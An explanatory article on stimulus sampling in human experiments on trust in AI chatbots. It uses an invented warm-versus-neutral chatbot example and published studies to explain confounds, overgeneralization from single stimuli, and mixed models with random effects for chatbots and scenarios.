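# Stimulus sampling and generalization in human studies of AI trust

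## How people's trust in AI is studied

Experiments on trust in artificial intelligence (AI) measure whether people trust a chatbot or another AI system, act on its advice or change their minds after talking to it. Researchers recruit hundreds or thousands of people, show them the system and record what they think or do afterwards. A stimulus is whatever a participant sees or talks to in an experiment, such as a chatbot, a written conversation, a medical question or a political topic. Stimulus sampling means using several instances of a category, such as several warm chatbots, rather than just one. Generalization means drawing conclusions about people and AI at large from the people and stimuli in the experiment.

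In an invented experiment, one thousand adults ask a chatbot about a recurring headache. Half get a warm chatbot, which thanks them for asking and sympathizes. The other half get a neutral one, which gives the same medical advice without the sympathy. Everyone rates how much they trust the chatbot, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The warm chatbot averages 5.1 and the neutral one 4.8, and the headline reads "warm AI is trusted more".

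A persona is the character that researchers give a chatbot, such as warm or neutral. The scenario is the situation in which people meet the chatbot, such as having a headache. The chatbot may follow a script, or it may use a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text, to write replies live. Researchers usually give a live model its persona through a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that set how the model behaves. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) made a chatbot warm with lines such as "You are a warm, friendly assistant."

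### One experiment from start to finish

The same three researchers, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), also ran a real experiment similar to the invented one. For *Personalized to Persuade*, they recruited 429 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They excluded 22, leaving 407: one had not consented, twelve could not repeat a word the chatbot had given them, and nine finished suspiciously fast or slowly. People who sign up for such a site are not a random sample of the public, and some researchers pay for better samples. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, used representative panels across ten countries.

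Participants in the British experiment first described their work or studies and their hobbies. They then read about Harborview, a fictional city with a worsening flood problem, where a group of experts wanted to set money aside against the risks of a new barrier system. Each participant approved or rejected the experts' budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100.

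Participants were then randomly assigned to one of four groups of 100 to 103 people. Each group talked to a different version of an assistant that ran on OpenAI's model GPT-5.4. The assistant was either warm or neutral, and it either did or did not explain things in terms of the participant's own background. The warm versions greeted participants, praised their questions and used emojis. All four versions used the same prepared counterarguments against the experts. Afterwards participants decided on the budget again, restated their confidence and filled in questionnaires, including a check on whether they had noticed the warmth, which they had. Half of the participants finished the whole study in about twelve minutes or less.

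Random assignment lets researchers draw conclusions about causes. If people picked their own chatbot, trusting people might pick the warm one, and its higher ratings would then reflect who chose it. Random assignment spreads trusting and suspicious people roughly evenly across the groups, so a difference too large to be due to chance should come from what the groups saw. The comparison group need not use an experimental chatbot. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and randomly assigned each person either to get help from a language model or to use a source of their own choosing.

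Random assignment balances the groups of participants, but it doesn't remove unintended differences between the chatbots. Any such difference that accompanies the intended one is a confound, meaning another possible explanation for the result. In the Harborview experiment, the tailored answers were about 21 words longer than the others, and both warmth and tailoring made the answers easier to read. When Yazan and colleagues accounted for length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer statistically significant.

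Some studies show participants a transcript instead of having them chat with an AI. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people to rate 15 short written exchanges about chest pain, rashes and other complaints. Some of the advice was wrong, and between 11% and 36% of participants, depending on the exchange, agreed that it was accurate. The researchers did not randomize the order of the exchanges or vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, so they present their results as associations.

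### Trust, reliance, belief and behaviour

In the Harborview experiment, warmth detectably changed only one of the three main outcomes. Participants did not trust the warm assistants significantly more or less than the neutral ones. Among the versions without tailoring, warmth made the assistant less persuasive, by about 7 points on the 100-point confidence scale. Warmth had no detectable effect on decisions. In every group, between 54% and 60% of the participants who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat. A researcher who had measured only one of these outcomes would have reached a different conclusion about warmth.

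Researchers in this field treat trust as an attitude that people report. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) uses the most common definition, which comes from John Lee and Katrina See (2004). They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers measure it by asking participants to rate statements such as "I am confident in the AI" or "The AI is dependable" from 1 to 7.

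The questionnaires used to measure trust are less sound than their average scores suggest. Scharowski and colleagues tested two of them by showing 1,485 people videos of chatbots and self-driving cars that behaved well or badly (one chatbot said 50 was bigger than 5,000). The more popular questionnaire, from 2000, treats distrust as the low end of trust. It worked acceptably only after the researchers dropped two of its twelve statements and scored trust and distrust separately. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues found in *How Reliable Are AI User Studies?* that researchers commonly write their own trust questions or adapt old ones, so two studies that both report an average of 5.1 may not have measured the same thing.

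Reliance is acting on what the system puts forward. In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six multiple-choice factual questions after seeing a chatbot's answer to each, three of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Participants relied on the chatbot when they chose its answer. This design also separates good reliance from bad. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and warn that trust ratings do not reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately. Someone may trust a system and still check its answers, or distrust it but use it because they have no alternative.

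When the chatbot was wrong, participants had about twice the odds of agreeing with the warm version as with the neutral one, after adjustment for other factors. When it was right, the estimated effect was nearly as large but not quite statistically significant.

Measuring belief change requires asking for people's opinions twice, before and after an attempt to persuade them. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, describes a version of this method with more than 76,000 participants and persuasive conversations covering 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after the conversation. The researchers then compared the average opinion afterwards with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation, since opinions can drift a little without any persuasion.

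Some studies measure what people do when they have something at stake. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) gave participants the chance to sign a real petition with their own name and email address. A persuasive chat raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. Other studies have participants give away money or points. In the donation experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants who talked to an AI gave away 14.7 percentage points more of a £1 bonus than those who talked to professional canvassers. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used a game in which participants could give some of their 100 points to a chatbot. The points given were tripled, and the chatbot decided how many to return.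 By contrast, a participant who ticks "I would follow the advice", as in Denecke and Gabarron's survey, has only stated an intention.

Results for one outcome may not carry over to another. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much each version of their AI changed opinions and how much it increased signing (0.05 across 15 versions in the first study and 0.18 across 8 strategies in the second). These are few data points, and even with 15, a true correlation of 0.5 in either direction would be hard to rule out. But the strategy rankings also suggest a weak link, since presenting many facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst of the eight for producing signatures.

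### How sure an average is

In the headache experiment, the warm group averaged 0.3 points more trust. Whether that is a large difference depends first on how much individuals differ. Variance measures this spread as the average squared distance from the group average. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the trust scale. Suppose the standard deviation is 1.5 points in both groups, which makes the variance 2.25.

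A different sample of 1,000 people would have produced slightly different averages. The standard error measures how much a result typically varies between such samples. For the difference between two groups of 500, it is √(2.25/500 + 2.25/500), or about 0.095 points. Halving it takes four times as many people.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the result, which in this case gives a range of 0.11 to 0.49. If the researchers repeated the experiment many times with fresh participants and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. Because this interval excludes zero, the researchers would call the result statistically significant. The donation experiment's interval ran from 11.3 to 18.1 percentage points, which leaves little doubt about the direction of the effect. The 7-point loss of persuasiveness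 at Harborview had a standard error of 3.3 points, so the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points, a range too wide to support firm conclusions.

A false positive is a result that looks like an effect when there is none. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false positive in each test, so if they run twenty experiments on something that makes no difference, on average one will appear to show an effect. The risk of getting at least one false positive grows with the number of tests, and reaches 54% with fifteen independent tests of effects that do not exist. Hackenburg and colleagues corrected for this when they compared eight persuasion strategies with the control group.

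All of these quantities, as computed here, reflect only chance variation among participants. With 10,000 people instead of 1,000, the interval for the headache experiment would narrow to between 0.24 and 0.36, but the experiment would still use the same warm chatbot.

### Who uses the results

Policymakers and AI developers, as well as psychologists, are interested in these experiments. AISI studies persuasion to find out where the real risks are and to help design safeguards and standards, although it sees little evidence so far that anyone is using AI to persuade people maliciously on a large scale. Google DeepMind has evaluated its own models for manipulation with human participants. Legislators considering limits on human-like or persuasive chatbots need to know whether the feature they would restrict does any harm. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues complain that, because such experiments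 are lacking, policy debate on human-like AI has had to rely on theory derived mostly from Western populations.

Manipulation, over-reliance and dependence are separate safety concerns and need different measures. A trust rating is relevant to all three but isn't enough to establish any of them. Studies can look for manipulation in changed beliefs and behaviour, and for over-reliance in people's acceptance of wrong answers. Dependence, meaning that people come to need a chatbot or give up other sources of help, develops over weeks or months, so a twelve-minute session can hardly measure it.

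A regulator who reads "warm AI is trusted more" will also apply the finding to things the experiment may not have tested, such as other companies' chatbots, next year's models, and questions about chest pain or a child's fever. Even careful studies can include a wide range of people but few AI systems. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recruited participants in ten countries but used only one model, GPT-4o, which they list among their limitations. The two experiments by Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang also give reason for caution about generalizing. Warmth increased agreement with wrong answers in one and had no detectable effect on decisions in the other. The models, the tasks and the way warmth was expressed all differed, so it is impossible to tell from these two experiments which difference mattered.

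The headache experiment sampled 1,000 people, and its confidence interval gives a fair idea of how another 1,000 would respond. But it tested only one warm chatbot and one neutral chatbot in a single scenario, so its conclusion may not apply to warm AI in general.

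## What a single chatbot can stand for

Wells and Windschitl (1999) argued in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that a study that uses a single instance to represent each category, as the headache experiment did, has a functional sample size of one, however many people take part.

Wells and Windschitl take their examples from social psychology, where the stimulus is often a person. In one, participants watch either a man or a woman deliver the same scripted speech, and the researcher attributes any difference in persuasion to the speaker's gender. In another, white participants watch a staged robbery by a black or a white actor and misidentify the black actor more often, and the researcher concludes that white eyewitnesses have more trouble identifying black people. Both experiments compare two individuals, who differ in far more than gender or race. Wells and Windschitl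 recommend stimulus sampling whenever members of a category might differ in ways that affect the outcome.

### Confounds and limited reach

A single stimulus causes different problems depending on whether it is what the researchers vary. In the headache experiment, the researchers vary the chatbot, so any difference between the two chatbots besides warmth, such as the length of their replies, is a confound, and the researchers cannot be sure that people were responding to warmth. Wells and Windschitl describe this as a threat to construct validity, which concerns whether a manipulation represents the concept that the researchers name.

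Suppose every participant talks to the same chatbot, and the researchers tell half of them that doctors have checked its advice. The chatbot's quirks are the same for both groups, so they cannot by themselves explain a difference in trust. If the group told about the doctors trusts the chatbot more, the researchers can conclude that being told this raised trust in this chatbot, but not that it would do the same for a blunter chatbot or one that people already trusted. Wells and Windschitl give the example of a memory experiment in which everyone sees the same face and only the instructions vary. Their criticism does not apply to such designs, although they accept that the result might not hold for other faces.

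A researcher who tests one chatbot can avoid overgeneralizing by limiting the claim to that chatbot, as in "approval by doctors raised trust in this chatbot." Limiting the claim does not remove a confound, however. If people trusted the warmer version because its replies were longer, "warmth raised trust in this chatbot" is still false.

### Forty-two witnesses

Stimulus sampling matters more when the members of a category differ more. Wells and Windschitl's main evidence comes from research on courtroom witnesses. Several teams filmed a child or an adult giving the same scripted testimony and asked mock jurors how credible the witness was. Jurors rated children less credible than adults in some studies, and children as young as six to eight more credible in others, while some studies found no difference. The teams used one witness of each age, or in some cases two.

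In 1989 Wells, Turtle and Luus studied 14 eight-year-old, 14 twelve-year-old and 14 adult witnesses, with seven people rating the credibility of each. The ratings varied far more within the age groups than between them. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult. This helps explain why experiments with one child and one adult had disagreed.

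Scripted witnesses may differ less than these data suggest. The 42 witnesses spoke in their own words, so some of the variation probably came from what they said. Each witness's average is also imprecise because it comes from only seven raters, which adds to the variation. But the earlier teams could not have known whether their own witnesses varied less, because one child and one adult can't show how much witnesses vary within an age group.

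When two categories really do differ, a single pair can also show the opposite difference. Wells and Windschitl raised the adults' scores until they overlapped with the eight-year-olds' by about half, then calculated how often a randomly drawn child would be more credible than a randomly drawn adult. Assuming evenly spread scores, this happened in 21 of the 196 possible pairs, or 10.7%. With an overlap of 71%, it happened in 45 pairs, or 23%. They call it a diametrical error when an experiment finds a significant difference in the opposite direction from the real one. Recruiting more participants makes this error more likely, because a misleading gap is then more likely to reach statistical significance.

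Adding a second witness of each age helps less than one might expect. If children and adults are equally credible on average, two randomly chosen children will still both score higher than two randomly chosen adults, or both score lower, a third of the time. With three of each, the chance of such a complete split is one in ten.

### The argument step by step

Applied to the headache experiment, the case against the headline "warm AI is trusted more" has three premises:

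1. Each condition contains one instance of its category, here one warm chatbot and one neutral chatbot.
2. Chatbots within a category differ in how much people trust them.
3. The design gives no way to separate the effect of the category from the peculiarities of the instance.

If all three hold, the 0.3-point difference is weak evidence about warm chatbots in general, because the data fit several explanations equally well. Warmth might add 0.3 points. It might add nothing, with the longer replies accounting for the whole difference. Or it might subtract 0.2 points while the extra length adds 0.5.

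Anyone can check the first premise by reading how the researchers built their conditions. The second is an empirical claim and may be false. Wells and Windschitl accept that in some cases nobody could plausibly expect meaningful variation within a category, and that researchers then don't need to prove its absence. The third depends on how the researchers made the stimuli, and it is the most promising one to challenge.

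Researchers also cannot rule out a quirk of the stimulus by pointing to a large effect or to an interaction, meaning an effect that differs between groups of participants. In the 1989 data, a researcher who happened to pick the most credible child and the least credible adult would have found an enormous effect of age. And if the warm chatbot raised trust only among older people, they could just as well have liked something about that particular chatbot other than its warmth.

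### Two scripts that differ by a few words

A defender of the headache experiment can deny the third premise. Researchers can vary a chatbot's warmth while changing little else, which nobody can do with a speaker's sex. They write one script, add a few warm sentences to make the second, and keep the rest identical. Whatever the scripts share, including the medical advice and the chatbot's name, cannot on its own explain the difference in trust.

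This is a good reply, and Wells and Windschitl accept much of it. They allow matching as an alternative to sampling, so a researcher studying violent films might look for a violent and a nonviolent scene that are equally interesting and equally well produced. They also suggest changing only what participants are told, for example that a man or a woman wrote the text, though they warn that such a cue may make little impression. Editing a script controls more than matching does. It is therefore too harsh to say that the experiment has a functional sample size of one, because it does show that adding these sentences to this script raised trust.

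It remains unclear what the sentences stand for, because they express warmth but also lengthen the reply, and some people may find them insincere. Padding the neutral script would equalize the lengths but introduce filler. A chatbot can also be warm in many ways, and someone who disliked the emojis in the Harborview experiment might not object to kindness.

Even a small edit to a chatbot's answers is one instance of a category. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations. Whether an answer had one citation or five made no significant difference, but people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with accurate ones. A researcher who tried only one kind of citation would have measured the effect of that kind, and might well have reported it as the effect of citations in general.

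The same edit can also introduce different confounds in different scenarios. In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) reanalysed an experiment with 20 pairs of short stories about secret transgressions, which were intentional in one version and unintentional in the other. Participants judged whether it was acceptable to reveal the secret. Intention mattered on average, but nearly half of the pairs did not show the predicted effect, and the effect was statistically significant in only 11 of the 20 pairs when each was analysed on its own.

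The largest effect came from a story in which John cut himself, either deliberately to deal with emotional pain or by accident while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn wondered whether people approved of telling someone because John needed help, rather than to punish a transgression. In another story, Kathy either kept opera tickets secret to surprise her husband or forgot to put the date on their calendar. The effect was reversed in that story, perhaps because surprising someone is not immoral. Simonsohn says these explanations are speculative. But a researcher who had used only John's story would have found a large effect of intention and had no reason to doubt the punishment explanation.

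*Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (2025), by Simonsohn, Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis, makes the general case that the usual ways of choosing stimuli make confounds likely, and that reporting only averages hides them. Simonsohn thinks researchers have worried for at least 60 years about whether results carry over to other stimuli, when they should have asked whether the effect arises for the hypothesized reason. Wells and Windschitl had already raised the second question in 1999.

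Both questions matter for chatbots. Even if the warm sentences in the headache script do work through warmth, they might still irritate someone who has just reported chest pain and wants to know whether to call an ambulance. Careful editing of one script cannot rule that out.

### Whether psychologists notice

Wells and Windschitl suspected that most psychologists understand the problem in principle but overlook it in practice. They e-mailed a description of a fictional experiment to psychology faculty and students at three large American universities, and 226 people replied. In the fictional experiment, a man and a woman asked 1,020 people for directions in cities and small towns across the United States. The man got directions from 88% of the people he asked and the woman from 57%, and the researcher concluded that the asker's gender makes a difference.

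Some recipients read about "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice", while others read the same story with the names Frank Miller and Judy Tendore. Everyone rated how valid the conclusion was and listed any flaws in the method.

Without the names, none of the undergraduates, fewer than 10% of the graduate students and 8% of the faculty objected that the experiment had used only one man and one woman. With the names, 8% of the undergraduates, 46% of the graduate students and 63% of the faculty objected. The names also lowered the graduate students' and faculty's validity ratings, but the undergraduates' ratings did not change significantly. Most people who spotted the flaw did not say how many more men and women they wanted, and those who did almost always asked for one or two.

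Only 48 faculty members replied, so the 8% is probably two people out of about 24. The gap between 8% and 63% is still too wide to be due to chance. The experiment also has the kind of limitation it examined, because everyone read the same fictional study. The names convincingly explain the difference, but psychologists might be better or worse at spotting the problem in a study of chatbots, for example.

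Wells and Windschitl observe that published papers nearly always use the category label. A recent example is *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025), a trial with parents of children who had not had the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV) or whose vaccination status was unknown. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had prompted to encourage vaccination in either its default style or a shorter conversational one. The public health materials came from the governments of the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. A title naming GPT-4o and the three governments would be clumsier, but it would prompt more readers to ask about other chatbots and materials.

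### Famous products and absurd mistakes

The problem is harder to see when a stimulus seems typical. Wells and Windschitl imagine a researcher who tests whether rock music disturbs learning more than classical music does by playing the Rolling Stones to one group and Beethoven to the other. Both choices feel right because they resemble the ideal of their category, but the average rock band sounds less like the Rolling Stones than the choice suggests, and most classical music is not by Beethoven.

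Treating ChatGPT as representative would be the same mistake. Many people think of it when they hear "AI", but that does not make their trust in it typical. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) asked people to rank AI assistants by trust. Among those who ranked both products being compared, 60% put ChatGPT above Google's Gemini and 61% put it above Microsoft's Copilot, but 59% put Anthropic's Claude above ChatGPT. Trust in AI in general did not differ in this way between users of different platforms. On every major platform, between 35% and 37% of users said they broadly trusted AI.

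Some of this trust does not come from using the product. Of the people who had heard of ChatGPT but never used it, 54% ranked it among their three most trusted platforms, and for Gemini the figure was 60%. Participants who know they are talking to ChatGPT may therefore already have an opinion of it that does not come from the system prompt. Hiding the brand would reduce this problem. The rankings support the second premise of the argument, but only for reputation. They don't show how much more people trust one product than another, or how people would rate the same assistants without their names.

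Unlike famous products, some stimuli are so extreme that hardly any real system resembles them. When Scharowski and colleagues tested the most popular trust questionnaire, they used one video to represent trustworthy chatbots and one to represent untrustworthy chatbots. The trustworthy chatbot correctly answered simple questions, such as whether a mouse is smaller than an elephant. The untrustworthy one got such questions wrong, claiming for example that the sky was brown. Average trust was 4.57 for the first and 2.00 for the second on the 7-point scale, a gap of about two standard deviations.

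The questionnaire can evidently distinguish a sensible chatbot from an absurd one. Chatbots in actual use differ in subtler ways, such as how often they get a difficult medical question wrong, and these videos cannot show whether the questionnaire would detect such differences. The gap in the headache experiment was roughly a ninth as large. Scharowski and colleagues call for tests in other settings, such as medical diagnosis, but do not mention the need for more examples of good and bad chatbots.

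The correlation between trust and distrust scores reflected the choice of videos as well as the questionnaire. It was −0.70 across all the videos, including those of self-driving cars. Much of this comes from the contrast between very good and very bad AI, which moved the two scores in opposite directions. The published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about −0.45 among people who had watched the same video. Less extreme videos would probably have produced a weaker overall correlation, which would, if anything, have strengthened the researchers' case for scoring trust and distrust separately.

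### The other side of the comparison

An experiment measures a difference, so the comparison condition matters as much as the chatbot. In the HPV trial, the same chatbot would look better against a dull government leaflet than against an excellent one. The researchers partly guarded against this by including a third group that saw no message. If the chatbot beats the leaflet, this group helps to show whether the chatbot did well or the leaflet did badly. But the researchers matched the materials to each parent's country, so within any one country the trial still compared GPT-4o with a single government's materials.

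A researcher might conclude that people distrust AI or that labelling AI content is harmless, depending on what the AI label is compared with. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants judged comments, some of them containing faulty reasoning, under labels that attributed them to a human, an AI or a mixture of the two. A control group saw no label. Among the 415 people who correctly identified their condition, average trust was 3.69 for "human", 2.88 for "AI" and 2.71 with no label. Trust was therefore 0.81 points lower with the AI label than with the human label, but it was slightly higher than with no label, a difference that was not significant.

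Studies that compare AI with people can also sample many people but only one AI model. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes two experiments in which participants talked about their feelings with either a human or an AI. Each conversation in the human condition had a different listener, so hundreds of people served as listeners. The AI condition used only ChatGPT in the first experiment and only Claude in the second, which the researchers ran to check the first results with another model.

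The second model is an improvement, since a result that held only for ChatGPT would probably have made the two models disagree. But agreement between two models is not strong evidence about AI in general. Suppose that AI systems are on average exactly as good as human listeners, with half better and half worse. Two systems chosen at random would then both be better or both be worse than the human average half the time.

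In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, the control group chose their own sources. The researchers gave up control over what those people read, but the result does not depend on one leaflet that the researchers happened to choose.

### How common single stimuli are

Nobody seems to have counted how many experiments on trust in AI use only one chatbot, transcript or video per condition. The closest figure comes from media psychology. Of 306 experiments from ten years of the journal *Media Psychology* and from highly cited work elsewhere, 65% used only one media message per condition. Together these experiments had tens of thousands of participants, and their conclusions were about large categories of media.

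Reviews of research on AI and robots have counted other features of studies. Scharowski and colleagues cite estimates that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires and that only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measure distrust. A review of 827 experiments on human-robot interaction found that participants came mostly from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. The proportion of single-stimulus designs could well be lower in AI research than the 65% in media psychology, since a second system prompt takes minutes to write, but without a count this is a guess.

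The missing numbers also affect meta-analyses, which average the results of many experiments and usually give more weight to those with more participants. Wells and Windschitl imagine two experiments on gender and persuasion, one with 300 participants and one speaker of each gender, and the other with 150 participants and 15 speakers of each gender. The usual method would give the first experiment twice the weight of the second. They think the second deserves at least as much weight, and they knew of no meta-analysis that had taken the number of stimuli into account.

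## Treating chatbots and scenarios as random effects

Language researchers encountered this problem with words. In a hypothetical example, people recognize twenty nouns faster than twenty verbs, and the researcher concludes that nouns are easier to recognize. The usual test can support a conclusion about how other people would respond to the same forty words, but not about other nouns and verbs. Herbert Clark (1973) called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

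As Chang and Lane (2016) explain in *Generalizing across stimuli as well as subjects*, Clark argued that if an analysis ignores the differences between stimuli, the probability of a false positive approaches 100% as the number of participants grows. Any two small sets of words differ slightly in difficulty, and a study with enough participants will detect the difference. Forster and Dickinson (1976) simulated language experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, false positives were at least ten times as common as they should have been.

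Chang and Lane illustrate the problem with made-up data in which three people rate three flavours of ice cream and three other people rate three flavours of cake. In one version, the flavours of each food score about the same. In the other, each person's average is unchanged, but one cake scores 8.0 and the other two score 2.0 and 2.3. The usual test uses only each person's average, so it finds a significant preference for ice cream in both versions (p = 0.024, where anything below 0.05 counts as significant). A test that also accounts for the flavours finds a significant preference in the first version but not in the second (p = 0.38), where the result depends heavily on which cakes the researcher chose.

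*Stimuli as fixed effect fallacy* (Baguley, 2012) describes how language researchers, even after noticing the problem, ran two separate tests, one averaging over the words and the other over the people. If both were significant, they concluded that the effect would hold for new words and new people. But each test averages away the variation that the other measures, so both can be significant when a test that combines the two kinds of variation is not.

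Social psychologists use faces, names and video clips as stimuli where Clark's colleagues used words. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) complained that their field seldom took the sampling of stimuli into account, despite numerous warnings from Clark, from Wells and Windschitl, and from others. They recommended mixed models, which treat both participants and stimuli as samples. Researchers have been slow to adopt these models. Chang and Lane checked two 2015 issues of a journal on learning and memory and found 34 articles that aimed to generalize to new stimuli as well as new people, of which only 12 used a mixed model.

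### What the conclusion covers

A factor is a fixed effect if the conclusion covers only the levels tested, and a random effect if those levels stand for a larger population that the conclusion is meant to cover. In the headache experiment, warmth is a fixed effect because the researchers want only to compare warm with neutral. The participants are a random effect because the researchers want to draw conclusions about people beyond the 1,000 in the study.

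Whether to treat chatbots as a fixed or random effect depends on the claim. A company that wants to know which of its two chatbots customers trust more can treat them as fixed, and the ordinary test gives the right answer. The claim that "warm AI is trusted more" covers chatbots that nobody tested, so the analysis needs to treat chatbots as a random effect.

Chang and Lane instead define an effect as random only if the researcher chose its levels at random, which would make almost every chatbot in a trust experiment a fixed effect. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, use a definition closer to the one above: stimuli are random if others would have served the researchers' purposes just as well, however carefully the researchers chose them. Participants are rarely chosen at random either, as Wolsiefer, Westfall and Judd (2016)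 point out in *Modeling stimulus variation in three common implicit attitude tasks*, but researchers still treat them as a sample.

Some experiments don't need random effects for their stimuli. Baguley notes that a single stimulus can refute a sweeping claim, such as the claim that warmth always raises trust. He also notes that some stimuli hardly vary, like bars of the same brand of chocolate. Westfall and colleagues exclude continuous factors, such as drug dose. The length of a chatbot's replies is also continuous, so researchers can enter it into the analysis as a number.

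### The model term by term

A mixed model contains both fixed and random effects. If the headache experiment covered several medical complaints instead of one, a mixed model of the trust ratings could look like this:

Y = β₀ + β₁c + P + S + Dc + e

- Y is the rating that one participant gives after one conversation.
- β₀ is the average trust across both conditions, here 4.95.
- β₁ is the condition effect, the average difference that warmth makes, here 0.30. The number c is +½ for the warm chatbot and −½ for the neutral one, so each condition lies half of the difference away from the average.
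- P is the participant's own tendency. A trusting person might rate any chatbot 0.80 points higher than most people would.
- S belongs to the stimulus, here the medical complaint. People might trust any chatbot 0.20 points more about headaches than about the average complaint.
- D is the stimulus-by-condition term, which shows how far the effect of warmth for this complaint departs from its average. If warmth adds only 0.20 points when people ask about headaches, D is −0.10.
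- e is the residual, which covers everything else, such as the participant's mood that day.

A trusting person who asks the warm chatbot about a headache might give a rating of 4.95 + 0.15 + 0.80 + 0.20 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 6.00, where the last number is the residual. For P, S, D and e, the model mainly estimates how much they vary. The standard deviation of D, called the effect heterogeneity τ, matters most for generalization. If τ is zero, warmth has the same effect on trust for every complaint.

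*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2016) gives a fuller model, with terms for effects such as a person's unusual fondness for warmth or dislike of one particular stimulus. An experiment with one conversation per person cannot separate these terms from P and e. It can only estimate the total variance among people who had the same stimulus, which is σ².

Stimuli are crossed with condition if each one appears in every condition, as when a warm and a neutral chatbot answer the same questions about headaches, rashes and fevers. They are nested within condition if each one appears in only one condition, as when researchers compare ten warm chatbot products with ten neutral ones.

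Participants can also be crossed with stimuli, as in Denecke and Gabarron's survey, where all 115 people rated the same 15 exchanges. This gave 1,725 ratings per question, but they were not independent, since a trusting person tends to rate everything highly. Several ratings per person allow the model to estimate how much people differ in their overall ratings (P), and if each person meets both the warm and the neutral chatbot, these differences cancel out of the comparison. Judd and colleagues warn that people who have seen both conditions may carry impressions over from one to the other or guess what the study is about. Few people would hold fifteen conversations, though most would read fifteen short exchanges, so experiments with live chatbots often use only one conversation per person.

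### Different chatbots in each condition

Suppose the researchers now average several trust questions instead of asking one, and the standard deviation among people who talk to the same chatbot falls from 1.5 to 1.2, so σ² is 1.44. Suppose also that the average trust in chatbots of the same kind varies with a standard deviation σ_S of 0.3 points. About two-thirds of warm chatbots would be within 0.3 points of the average warm chatbot. Because each chatbot appears in only one condition, σ_S combines the variation from S and D.

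If the researchers test q chatbots in each condition, the average of the q chatbots misses the true average for their kind by an amount with variance σ_S²/q. With n people in each condition, split evenly among the chatbots, chance differences between people add σ²/n. The variances of independent errors add up, and the experiment compares two conditions, so the variance of the difference is

2(σ_S²/q + σ²/n).

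The usual test leaves out the first term, the variance between chatbots. With 500 people per condition, it gives a standard error of √(2 × 1.44/500), or 0.076. With one chatbot per condition, the correct standard error is √(2 × (0.09 + 0.00288)), or 0.43, more than five times as large. Differences between chatbots account for about 97% of the variance in that calculation. The correct standard error falls to 0.15 with ten chatbots per condition and to 0.11 with thirty.

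Now suppose that people trust warm and neutral chatbots equally on average. Under the usual test, any difference larger than about 0.15 points counts as significant. When the real standard error is 0.43, about 73% of experiments would produce a difference that large, so the false positive rate would be 73% instead of 5%. It would still be about a third with ten chatbots per condition, and about 17% with thirty.

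Adding participants does not solve the problem. With one chatbot per condition, increasing the sample to 5,000 people per condition raises the false positive rate to 91%, which illustrates Clark's point. With ten chatbots per condition, recruiting ten times as many people lowers the correct standard error only from 0.15 to 0.14, and no number of people could lower it below 0.13.

According to Baguley, Clark pointed out that the usual test is correct if each participant gets a different random sample of stimuli, because the variation between stimuli is then already part of the variation between participants. If each of the 1,000 people talked to a different chatbot, the formula would give a standard error of 0.078, hardly more than the usual 0.076. In the two experiments that compared emotional support from people and from AI, only the human condition had this property, with a new listener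 for each conversation.

Researchers could give each participant's chatbot a newly written system prompt, but an experiment that ran 1,000 such prompts on the same model would still sample only one model.

### The same scenarios in both conditions

Suppose instead that the researchers keep one warm and one neutral chatbot but use ten scenarios, such as a headache, a rash and a child's fever. Each scenario appears in both conditions, with 50 people in each combination. Some complaints may make people more trusting of both chatbots, but this raises both averages equally and cancels out of the difference. The scenarios then affect the difference only through the stimulus-by-condition term D, which reflects that warmth may increase trust more for some complaints than for others.

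The true effect of warmth in a scenario therefore departs from the overall average by an amount with variance τ². The average of q scenarios departs from it by an amount with variance τ²/q. Chance differences between people add σ²/n for each condition, as before, so the variance of the difference is

τ²/q + 2σ²/n.

Suppose warmth adds 0.30 points on average across the ten scenarios, and τ is estimated at 0.25. The standard error is √(0.0625/10 + 2.88/500), or about 0.11. Because τ is estimated from only ten scenarios, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.26 standard errors to each side instead of about two. The 2.26 comes from the t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of scenarios. The interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.55.

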